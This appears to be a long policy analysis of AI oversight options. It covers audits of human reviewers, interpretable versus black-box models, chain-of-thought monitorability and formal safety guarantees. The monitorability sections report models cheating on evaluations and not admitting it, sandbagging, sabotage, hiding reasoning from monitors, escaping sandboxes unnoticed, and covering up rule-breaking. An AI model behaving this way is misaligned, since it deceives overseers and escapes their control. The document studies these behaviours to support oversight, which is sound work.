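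Next, the council plants known errors in the reviewers' normal work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks, so a high catch rate in a training room may not carry over to a busy office. Planted errors should also be rare. The medical trials put errors in half of the cases, and reviewers who expect that many will probably read more carefully than usual. The council could hide 100 errors among several thousand files over a few months and correct them automatically before any letters go out.

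Some of the planted errors should be omissions. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best found 71 and the worst 30. Together the reviewers found 93, and the seven they missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that checking only an agent's final output does not reliably catch its mistakes, so if the AI acts in several steps, the council should also plant errors in the intermediate steps.

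The council also has to count the correct decisions that staff overturn, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every planted error. Litvak did not measure these wrongly overturned decisions. If staff catch 60 of the 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. If they overturn 50 of 1,000 correct decisions, their true rate of wrongly overturning decisions is probably between 4% and 6.5%.

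If the audit finds that the AI is wrong in 4% of cases, staff with these rates would correct 240 errors and create 480 in 10,000 cases. The council should adopt this arrangement only if the AI's errors do at least twice as much harm as the reviewers'. It could instead send staff only the 1,000 cases about which the AI is least certain. If 25% of those are wrong, staff would correct 150 errors and create about 38, with a tenth of the work. The council would have to test this version too, since the cases the AI is uncertain about may also be harder for people.

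The council should set the pass mark before it sees the results, and repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the model, because an update can change the number and kind of errors. It should also tell reviewers the measured error rate. When Lijo told an AI reviewer that the drafts' error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, instead of none. Human reviewers might respond less sharply, but they also have reason to check less if they think errors are rare.

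Between tests, the council can track how often staff overturn the AI and how often later evidence supports their decision to do so. If the council wants to stop reviewing a type of case, the $3/n$ rule for clean test results applies. To be 95% confident that the AI is wrong in no more than 1% of such cases, auditors have to check about 300 at random and find no errors.

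## Requiring an interpretable model in place of a black box

Human reviewers check an AI system's decisions one at a time. With an interpretable model, experts can also check the rules behind all of its decisions before anyone relies on it. But those rules have to be simple enough to read, which may make the model less accurate.

### What the requirement allows

A scorecard would normally meet the requirement, as would a small decision tree, which asks a short series of yes-or-no questions, and an additive model, which scores each fact about a case separately and adds up the scores. The requirement excludes neural networks and large tree ensembles. Such an ensemble combines hundreds or thousands of decision trees, and although a person can read any one of them, they can't follow them all at once.

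There is no exact boundary between interpretable models and black boxes. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that no single definition of interpretability can suit every field. Interpretability depends on a model's size as well as its type. People can keep only about five to nine things in mind at once, so a decision tree with 5,000 branches is a black box for most purposes.

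An additive model for loans starts from a baseline risk and adjusts it for each fact about the applicant. If $p$ is the chance that the applicant fails to repay, the model calculates

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

Here $b$ is the baseline, and each $f$ is a curve that turns one fact into a score. Logistic regression, an older and simpler method, requires every curve to be a straight line. A modern additive model can learn, for example, that debt payments hardly affect the score until they reach 30% of income. The following applicant and scores are invented.

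| Fact | Applicant | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | −2.2 |
| Missed payments in the past two years | 2 | +0.9 |
| Share of income spent on debt | 45% | +0.6 |
| Years in current job | 6 | −0.4 |
| Age of oldest account | 12 years | −0.3 |
| Total | | −1.4 |

A total of −1.4 means a risk of $1/(1+e^{1.4})$, or about 20%. If the bank lends only when the risk is below 15%, it refuses the loan. With no missed payments, the score for that factor might be −0.2 instead of +0.9, which would lower the total to −2.5 and the risk to about 8%. The applicant would then get the loan, so she has reason to check whether she really missed those payments.

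When the effect of one fact depends on another, builders of an additive model can add a score for the pair and display it as a coloured grid. They can't display a combination of six facts this way, and *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models perform worse on data in which complicated combinations dominate.

### The pneumonia case

In the mid-1990s, American researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, when comparing a patient who died with one who survived, the neural network rated the one who died as higher risk 86% of the time, against 77% for logistic regression. Guessing would score 50% on this measure, which is called AUC.

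A less accurate model made of readable rules had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that relied on the rule might have sent these patients home without that treatment.

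The researchers were sure that the neural network had also learned to treat asthma as protective. They knew ways to correct this, but they could not tell what else it had learned, so they chose logistic regression for use on patients. More accuracy testing would not have helped, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients, and a model that treated asthma as protective scored better on them.

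In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) reanalysed one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, using an additive model that included some pairwise interactions. They found the asthma pattern again, along with two patterns the original team had missed: chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, perhaps because these patients also got faster care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* suggests that the 1990s neural network had probably learned the chest-pain pattern too. In an additive model, doctors can delete or redraw a misleading curve without changing the others.

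This readable model had an AUC of 85.8%, slightly above the 84.9% of boosted trees, an ensemble in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. But it had only 56 terms, while another model Caruana and colleagues built, to predict which patients would soon return to hospital, had more than 4,000. Doctors can look at the terms that matter most for one patient, but they are unlikely to search all 4,000 for another rule like the one about asthma. Whoever checks the model also needs to know medicine, because a programmer might have found nothing odd about the asthma rule.

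### Rudin's argument and the reply

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data have meaningful columns, such as age or income, and have been carefully prepared. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could interpret the results, it found errors in the data, and correcting them significantly improved the predictions.

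Rudin's main example is COMPAS, the proprietary risk score in the Wisconsin sentencing case. It uses more than 130 factors, but she reports that a model with three short rules, using little more than age and past crimes, predicts re-arrest equally well. The COMPAS questionnaire is also so long that if staff mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. Rudin thinks companies prefer black boxes partly because they can charge for each prediction, whereas nobody would pay repeatedly for three rules that fit on a card.

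Others expect interpretable models to be less accurate. The economist Diane Coyle writes in Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* that machine learning often involves a trade-off between performance and explainability, especially with neural networks. The legal scholars Babic and Cohen (2023) accept that an interpretable model will sometimes be less accurate, including in medicine. They would still rather accept that loss openly than rely on post-hoc explanations, which they call "fool's gold". They share Rudin's distrust of these explanations and disagree with her mainly about how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model instead, which researchers can measure.

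### How large the accuracy gap is

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared black-box and interpretable models on two public-policy tasks, predicting which Portuguese students would fail and predicting which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000. In both tasks, the best black box was less than one percentage point more accurate overall.

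The gap was larger on a measure closer to how a tax office would use the predictions. If inspectors can visit only a quarter of the houses, accuracy matters most for the quarter ranked highest. In that group, the best black box was right 85% of the time and the best interpretable model 78%, a difference of 350 correctly chosen houses over 5,000 inspections. For the students, both kinds of model scored 77% on this measure.

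Bell and colleagues did not test modern additive models. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven of these models with seven commonly used ones on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off.

Black boxes have improved since then. A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained on a vast number of tables, many of them artificial, that can make predictions about a new table without further training. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), such models have overtaken boosted trees on standard small and medium-sized benchmarks within about a year. In a November 2026 ranking of 99 methods in *TabAbax* (2026), Kumo-Tabular came first, winning about 95% of its comparisons with the others.

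A model that often outperforms others may do so by only a small margin. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data. TabPFN-3 had an average AUC of 76.4%, against 75.0% for the best boosted trees and 71.5% for logistic regression. The gap was much wider when the task was to predict how much of a loan the bank would lose after a default.

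| Task | Measure | Best black box | Best interpretable model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia deaths | AUC | 84.9% | 85.8% |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | AUC | 78.4% | 78.3% |
| Students who fail | Right in the top quarter | 77% | 77% |
| Expensive houses | Right in the top quarter | 85% | 78% |
| Loan defaults | AUC | 76.4% | 71.5% |
| Losses after default | Variation explained | 54% | 34% |

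The last two rows probably overstate how much performance is lost by requiring an interpretable model, because Baesens and colleagues did not test a modern additive model either. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) included one, the explainable boosting machine, which ranked below the best black boxes across 51 datasets. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa (2026) notes that most benchmark studies focus on general-purpose methods, so there is little guidance on how the best interpretable methods perform.

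The gap shrinks when the data contain few loans or few defaults. With only 750 past loans, logistic regression scored 67.3%, boosted trees 67.7% and TabPFN-3 70.0%. When Baesens and colleagues removed defaults until only one borrower in 400 failed to repay, logistic regression slightly outperformed boosted trees and came within three points of TabPFN-3. It also predicted the overall default rate almost exactly, while TabPFN-3 underestimated it in all 14 datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average. A bank can usually correct this error afterwards if it notices it.

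Rudin is therefore right that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict, but her claim that they rarely do on tabular data was easier to defend in 2018 than it is now. A good additive model may lose no accuracy when the data consist of a few dozen meaningful measurements, as in the pneumonia case, but a lender with tens of thousands of past loans could lose several points of accuracy by using one.

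Rudin proposes that for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A regulator could apply this rule by making the developer fit both kinds of model to the same data and report the results. If the black box performs better, the regulator has to weigh its advantage against the faults that readers might find in the interpretable model. Suppose a black box would save a lender $200,000 a year in bad loans. If there is a 5% chance each year of a hidden fault that costs $10 million, and experts reading an interpretable model would find half of such faults in time, interpretability is worth $250,000 a year. The lender should then choose the interpretable model, which comes out ahead by $50,000 a year.

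### Language, images and agents

None of these comparisons covers a chatbot. Each column in a table means something because people decided what to record, but a colour photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels is three million numbers, none of which means anything alone. If a cat in the photograph moves slightly to the left, nearly all the numbers around it change, so an additive model that scores each pixel separately can't recognise the cat in both places.

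Language has the same problem. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so a model that adds up a score for each word can't tell them apart. Scoring neighbouring pairs of words would separate these two sentences, but it would miss longer-range links, such as a contract clause whose meaning depends on a definition ten pages earlier. Baesens and colleagues describe neural networks as the uncontested leaders in language and vision, but say their results on tabular data have long been moderate.

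Rudin argues that developers can make even image models partly interpretable without losing accuracy. For example, a model can identify a bird by matching parts of the picture to similar parts of known birds and displaying the matches. A person can check whether the matches make sense, but a neural network still computes which parts are similar.

Replacing a general-purpose agent with an interpretable model is even less feasible, because an agent has to produce things rather than score them. An additive model can estimate the chance that a program contains a bug, but it can't write the program. For such systems, a regulator can at most require that experts be able to inspect the black box.

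Organisations can often separate extracting information from making the decision. The pneumonia model used findings from chest X-rays, such as a collapsed lung, but only as entries in a table. A bank could similarly use a language model to copy the income from a payslip, have a clerk check the number, and leave the decision to an additive model. The language model could still misread the payslip, but the clerk can see that mistake without knowing how the language model works.

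### Why explanations are a weaker substitute

Developers who want to keep a black box often add a post-hoc explanation. SHAP, a widely used method, divides responsibility for a prediction among the inputs. It averages how much the prediction changes when each input is added, across every possible order of adding them.

Suppose a black box refuses applicants who have both high debts and a short job history, and accepts everyone else. If SHAP compares a refused applicant with one who has neither problem, it assigns half of the refusal to each problem. The refused applicant might conclude that she has to solve both, even though solving either would get her the loan.

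Rudin objects that a perfectly faithful explanation would reproduce all of the model's reasoning, making the black box unnecessary. If a simpler explanation matches the black box in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are. It can also match the black box's outputs through different reasoning. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS scores that used race, and inferred that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only because race correlates with age and criminal history.

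In medicine, explanations have done little to help people notice errors. In a 2023 experiment, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the advice came with a heat map showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. The 2.2-point difference could easily be due to chance.

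Interpretable models can fail this test too. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes on unusual apartments, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

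Bell and colleagues also found that ordinary users did not understand interpretable models better than black boxes. They asked 336 people who worked in education or property to predict what a model would decide and to name its most important input. Users of black boxes did about as well as users of interpretable models, and found their models less confusing. Many people who saw a decision tree assumed the question at the top was the most important, even when it was not.

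Predicting a model's usual answer is different from finding a dangerous rule inside it. Someone could correctly predict that the pneumonia model would call an asthmatic patient low-risk without asking why. Readability helped in that case because specialists studied the model before hospitals used it. An organisation that buys an interpretable model and merely shows it to busy staff will probably miss most of the benefit.

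### What the law requires

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before modern AI. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, a refused applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons, so "You did not reach our minimum score" is not enough. The official commentary says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and that the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The invented applicant's letter could simply list missed payments and high debt.

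The commentary also lets lenders choose how to select the reasons, for example by finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average. Lenders can read these factors from an additive model's scores, but they have to estimate them for a black box, often with SHAP. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that a model's complexity does not excuse lenders from giving accurate reasons. It warned that lenders who rely on post-hoc explanations have to be able to check them, which may be impossible for some models.

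Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that rely on high-risk systems, including credit scoring and hiring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain clearly what role the AI played and the main elements of the decision, but it does not have to explain how the model works inside.

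European data-protection law also gives people a right to meaningful information about fully automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's highest court applied this right in the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that giving her a complex formula would not be a sufficient explanation, but that telling her how much different personal data would have changed the result might be. A company can find that out by changing the data and running the model again, even if the model is a black box. Unlike a SHAP score, the result is a direct observation of what the model does.

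In practice, lenders can still use black boxes under these rules. Baesens and colleagues describe boosted trees with a post-hoc explanation as the standard choice for lenders who want highly accurate scores. The rules exclude a model only if the lender cannot give accurate reasons for its decisions, and regulators would have to test the reasons to know whether they are accurate.

A buyer who wants an interpretable model has to specify its type and size in the contract, for example an additive model with at most 50 terms. If the contract asks only for an "explainable" system, the supplier can deliver a black box with SHAP explanations added.

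## Requiring that frontier models can be inspected

No interpretable model can do the work of a general-purpose agent, but regulators can still require that people be able to inspect black-box models. They could require developers to keep a model's written reasoning readable and informative, or to examine its internal computation before release. Companies already use written reasoning to supervise their agents, while methods for examining internal computation are still mostly at the research stage.

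### Why written reasoning helps supervisors

Most frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, in text that researchers call the chain of thought. Suppose a programmer tells an agent to fix a program so that it passes its tests, and the agent writes that deleting the tests would be easier. A monitor, usually another language model, can read that sentence and block the next command.

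*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) urged developers to preserve this ability. Its roughly forty authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK's AISI and elsewhere. Its examples of what misbehaving models write include "Let's sabotage" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

Models write such things partly because of their structure. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models, information about each piece of text passes through a fixed stack of layers in one direction. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down and reads it again. When a calculation has too many consecutive steps for the stack, the model therefore has to write out intermediate results, much as most people need paper to multiply 7,384 by 8,261. Models also write down reasoning they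 could do internally, but Korbak and colleagues consider this habit a weaker basis for safety because it can change.

The structural argument guarantees only that a hard task leaves some reasoning in the text, and that could be the harmless part. Some dangerous actions also need little reasoning. When AISI ran five leading models through 475 test runs each, all five cheated and often wrote nothing about it, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). When asked afterwards, they named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time.

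Even incomplete reasoning can help investigators. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the agents' reasoning was one of the only ways to piece together July's attack on Hugging Face (*Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, 2026).

### How to measure monitorability

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A rule needs a more measurable standard. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) use a language model to grade written reasoning on legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer).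 A clear proof that skips the hardest step would score well on legibility but badly on coverage. They found that the frontier models they tested did well on both, but they warn that the method does not show how a model would behave if it were trying to evade a monitor.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures what a monitor can correctly infer from the reasoning. The study used 13 evaluations in 24 test environments, of three types:

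- Researchers change something, such as adding a hint to a question, and check whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that the hint changed the answer.
- They set a problem with only a few valid solutions and check whether the monitor can tell which one the model used.
- They set a task on which they can reliably detect cheating, and check whether the monitor predicts it.

The main score is the share of positive cases the monitor flags multiplied by the share of negative cases it does not flag. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 80% of honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

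In almost every setting, monitors that read a model's reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only its actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Some behaviour was still hard to detect, and monitors scored very low on one test of whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear.

### The monitorability tax

A larger model does more computation for each word it writes, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. To measure the effect, OpenAI trained models with a hundredfold range of pretraining computation, ran each at several levels of reasoning effort, and compared their monitorability at equal scores in science, mathematics and programming. In general, a developer could get similar capability and better monitorability by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for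 longer.

OpenAI calls this tradeoff the monitorability tax. The developer has to use more computation to get equal capability, or accept slightly less capability than the large model would have with the same computation. OpenAI plots the tax on a chart but gives no single percentage for it. A hypothetical example shows how to calculate one.

| | Large model, brief reasoning | Small model, long reasoning |
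|---|---|---|
| Computation per word | 10 units | 2 units |
| Words per task | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Computation per task | 10,000 units | 16,000 units |

The tax here is 60%. If the small model writes twice as fast, each task also takes four times as long, a delay that OpenAI left out of its comparison. A bank might accept the tax and the delay for an agent that moves money overnight, but a translator whose customers are waiting probably would not.

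OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of them was well off the trend, so the exact shape of the trade-off is uncertain. The study also found that monitoring improved when the developer asked a model a follow-up question after it had answered, such as whether it used the hint, and let the monitor read the reasoning behind the reply. This uses extra computation only for the answers that someone wants to check.

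### What else readable reasoning costs

A developer might also have to give up designs that reason in hidden numerical states. A looped transformer passes information through some of its layers several times before it writes the next word. Between passes, the intermediate results are long lists of numbers, which a monitor can't read as text. Kahn reports that OpenAI used this technique, also known as recurrent depth, in part of GPT-6 Astra, and that it can considerably reduce the computing power needed for each prompt. Customers were complaining about prices at the time, so giving up the technique would have had a commercial cost.

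Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that if the reports were true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several other experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because once one company uses a little hidden reasoning, competitors may use more, until none of the reasoning is readable. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that monitoring might become harder for reasons unrelated to the architecture. Other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the loops to keep the reasoning readable. People on both sides had signed the 2025 paper (TNW, 2026).

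Tomek Korbak, that paper's first author, now works at OpenAI. According to Gizmodo, he attributes the decline in Astra's monitorability to the model's greater intelligence, not its architecture. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) also questions whether looping does much to hide the reasoning. Researchers could test this by training two models that differ only in the loop and comparing them. If Korbak is right, a ban on loops would make models more expensive without making them much easier to monitor.

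Training pressure on a model's visible reasoning can make that reasoning less informative, so a rule might also restrict such pressure. But the restriction could itself reduce safety. Korbak and colleagues think it plausible that correcting a model's reasoning directly could substantially improve its alignment, and they would let a developer accept a small loss of monitorability in return for a dramatic improvement in alignment.

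### The trend in 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI and several universities tested whether 13 models could alter their written reasoning on request, for example by avoiding a particular word. The models succeeded between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, according to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. OpenAI found this reassuring and called its article *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Six months later, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases with medium-length reasoning.

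AISI's report of 2 December found similar changes elsewhere. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The table takes its AISI figures from a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), and OpenAI's results from Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*.

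| Measure | Earlier models | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest mathematics problem solved without written steps, by the time a strong student needs | About 6 minutes | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Reasoning altered as instructed | 1.7% (GPT-5.5 Thinking), 16.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 60.9% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Attempts to leave a weakly protected sandbox that succeeded without an alert | Under 15% | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2), 32% (an unnamed developer's model) |

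The first row matters most for the structural argument, because a model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing out its reasoning can also plan more without writing the plan down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* supports AISI's figure with a separate estimate of roughly 15 to 40 minutes on a broader set of tasks. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

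The second row measures models' ability to alter their reasoning when researchers tell them to. AISI, which ran similar tests, has no data on how often models do this in ordinary use. Recent models also still struggle to keep doing this when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words.

The monitor in the sandbox test saw only the model's actions, so the third row covers the oversight that would remain if written reasoning stopped being useful. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. But monitoring actions alone is also becoming less effective, which makes readable reasoning harder to replace.

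Models also behave differently when they are told about the monitor. According to Financial Express, Astra sometimes wrote much less when OpenAI told it that someone was monitoring its reasoning. Some of its successful simulated attacks contained only commands and no written reasoning.

*Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year, developers will very probably be unable to rely on written reasoning as they do now. AISI is less pessimistic and still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Its evidence fits a gradual decline in monitors' effectiveness better than a sudden one, with monitors missing the simpler kinds of misbehaviour first.

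### How OpenAI decided to release Astra

OpenAI knew about the problem when it released Astra. According to The Stack, the system card reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The researchers found no evidence that it hid messages in ordinary-looking text.

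The company released the model anyway, and paid for monitoring whenever Astra uses tools. It argued that Astra behaved better than its predecessor, with about half as many flags for serious misalignment across more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks. That is relevant evidence, but if the system that raised the flags relied on written reasoning, part of the drop may have occurred because Astra's reasoning reveals less.

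Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's promise that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit". The company did not say where the limit is, so outsiders cannot tell how close Astra came to it.

### Examining the internal computation

Researchers can examine a model's internal computation without relying on what it writes. As a model processes text, it computes huge numbers of intermediate values, called activations. The simplest way to read them is with a probe, a small classifier trained to distinguish, for example, the activations recorded for 1,000 honest answers from those for 1,000 dishonest ones. Other methods split the activations into features, which are patterns that tend to appear with a recognisable idea, such as flattery or a software bug. Researchers can then strengthen or suppress a feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes, which is better evidence of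 cause than a correlation.

Anthropic used this last method before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. When its researchers suppressed features linked to recognising a test, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Models now recognise tests so often that few other methods can estimate how they behave when they don't suspect they are being tested.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes rare episodes in which early versions of the model broke rules and covered it up. Features associated with concealment were active at the time, even where the model's written reasoning was ambiguous. This helped the people investigating the episodes, but Anthropic held Mythos back because of its hacking skill, which ordinary tests had revealed. None of the other 2026 delays described earlier began with an interpretability finding either. OpenAI is still investigating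 activation monitoring as an addition to reading Astra's reasoning, according to Financial Express.

### Models built to be understandable

Researchers can also try to build a neural network whose computation is easier to follow. In an ordinary transformer, nearly every unit in one layer affects nearly every unit in the next. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on Python code and forced almost all of these connections to zero, so that each unit affected only a few others. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed every part of the model that the task didn't require. The remaining parts formed the circuit for that task, which was on average about 16 times smaller than the circuit from an ordinary model of similar quality.

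One task was to close a quotation with the right mark, single or double. The researchers could follow the whole calculation. One part of the circuit detects the opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. A later step copies that information to the end of the text, where the model writes the matching mark. In another circuit, which tracks nested brackets, they saw that the model was taking an average over the text. They predicted that a long enough text would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did. A regulator would want inspection to find failures in this way, by reading the model before they happen in use.

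Sparse models are prohibitively expensive at frontier scale. Gao and colleagues estimate that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of equal capability. Training Google's Gemini cost an estimated $191 million. At that ratio, an equally capable sparse model would cost $19 billion to $191 billion to train. Nobody knows whether the ratio would hold at that size, because the researchers had not managed to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of active connections. Sparse models are currently more useful for studying how networks compute than for replacing commercial models.

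### Whether interpretability can support a release decision

In an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei argued that researchers were in a race to understand models before the models became overwhelmingly powerful. He wanted something like a brain scan that could reveal deception or other faults before release, and said Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He was optimistic partly because of an exercise in which one team at Anthropic planted a fault in a model and several others tried to find it, some of which succeeded with the help of interpretability tools. He also suggested that governments require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability.

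Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied the following month in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He supports the research but doubts that it will produce a highly reliable test for deception. Current tools capture only part of a model's computation and make errors, so finding no deception does not show that there is none. He would use them alongside other methods. Korbak and colleagues, including Nanda, wrote that reliable interpretability tools for supervising agents would require further research breakthroughs.

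The planted-fault exercise does not answer Nanda's objection, because those teams knew there was something to find. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new model has a dangerous hidden aim, and that an examination would find it 40% of the time. A clean examination would then reduce the chance to about 3.1%, by the formula for updating after a clean week of testing. That reduction is useful, but it would rarely reverse a decision against release. A positive finding can matter much more. If researchers find a concealment feature active during a cover-up, and suppressing it changes what the model does, the developer has a good reason to delay the launch and investigate.

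### What a rule could ask today

A regulator could already require developers to publish monitorability results. OpenAI has released data and code for many of its tests and added results to the system cards of several older models, which shows that this is feasible. Each developer would run the same tests on its new model and the previous one, both normally and with the models instructed to evade the monitor. An outside evaluator would repeat some of the tests. Developers would also have to keep the written reasoning of agents that can do serious damage, so that investigators could read it after an incident.

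The regulator, or a large customer, should set the limit before the results come in and base it on how the system will be used. For example, a bank could require that the monitor on an agent with access to payments catch at least 95% of planted thefts, with no more than 1% false alarms. The supplier could meet both requirements with more readable reasoning, a better monitor or fewer permissions for the agent, whichever costs least. A chatbot that recommends films would need no such limit.

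The rule could require developers to give outside evaluators enough access to a model's internal computation to run probes and suppress features, and to report what the evaluators find. A worrying result should lead to more testing, but a clean result should not excuse the developer from any other test.

These requirements would exclude an agent that plans dangerous work entirely in hidden states, unless its developer could show that another monitor catches misbehaviour equally well. They would not exclude a model merely for being a looped transformer. Astra might pass for some uses and fail for others, and OpenAI would have to publish the figures needed to determine which. A rule requiring a full account of a model's computation would exclude every current frontier model.

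## Requiring a proof or statistical guarantee of safety

A developer can sometimes guarantee something about a system without understanding how it works. If every payment an agent makes must pass through a small program that blocks any above $1,000, the developer doesn't need to read the agent's reasoning to know that it can't make a $5,000 payment.

### What every guarantee needs

The main proposal for applying such guarantees to advanced AI comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in the field. They divide a guarantee into three parts:

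- a safety specification, which states precisely what must not happen
- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings
- a verifier, which checks the system against both and produces a proof or a bound on the chance of failure

For a lift, the specification might be that the doors never open unless the car is level with a floor. The world model describes how the motor, brakes and position sensor behave, and the verifier checks every sequence of events the model allows. If the sensor can freeze in cold weather and the engineers left that out of the world model, the proof is still valid, but the doors can open onto an empty shaft.

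A world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a proof that covers $n$ steps holds in reality with a probability of at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, this guaranteed minimum is 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest that operators could approve a system for a limited period and shut it down safely if it fails its next verification.

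### Certifying an image classifier

Randomised smoothing gives a statistical guarantee against one narrow failure, in which a small change to a picture changes a classifier's answer. It doesn't require access to the classifier's internal workings. The method makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, and takes the classifier's most common answer.

Suppose most of the copies of a photograph come back as "stop sign", and the sample is large enough to show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of all possible noisy copies would. No change to the photograph smaller than $R$ can then alter the majority answer, where

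$$R = s \times z$$

Here $s$ is the noise level and $z$ is 1.28, the point with 90% of the area under the standard normal curve to its left. With a noise level of 0.5, $R$ is about 0.64.

The formula works because changing the photograph by a distance $d$ shifts all the noisy copies by $d$. In the worst case, the share labelled "stop sign" falls from $\Phi(z)$ to $\Phi(z - d/s)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the area under the normal curve below $x$. This worst-case share reaches one half at a distance of 0.64, so "stop sign" keeps its majority after any smaller change.

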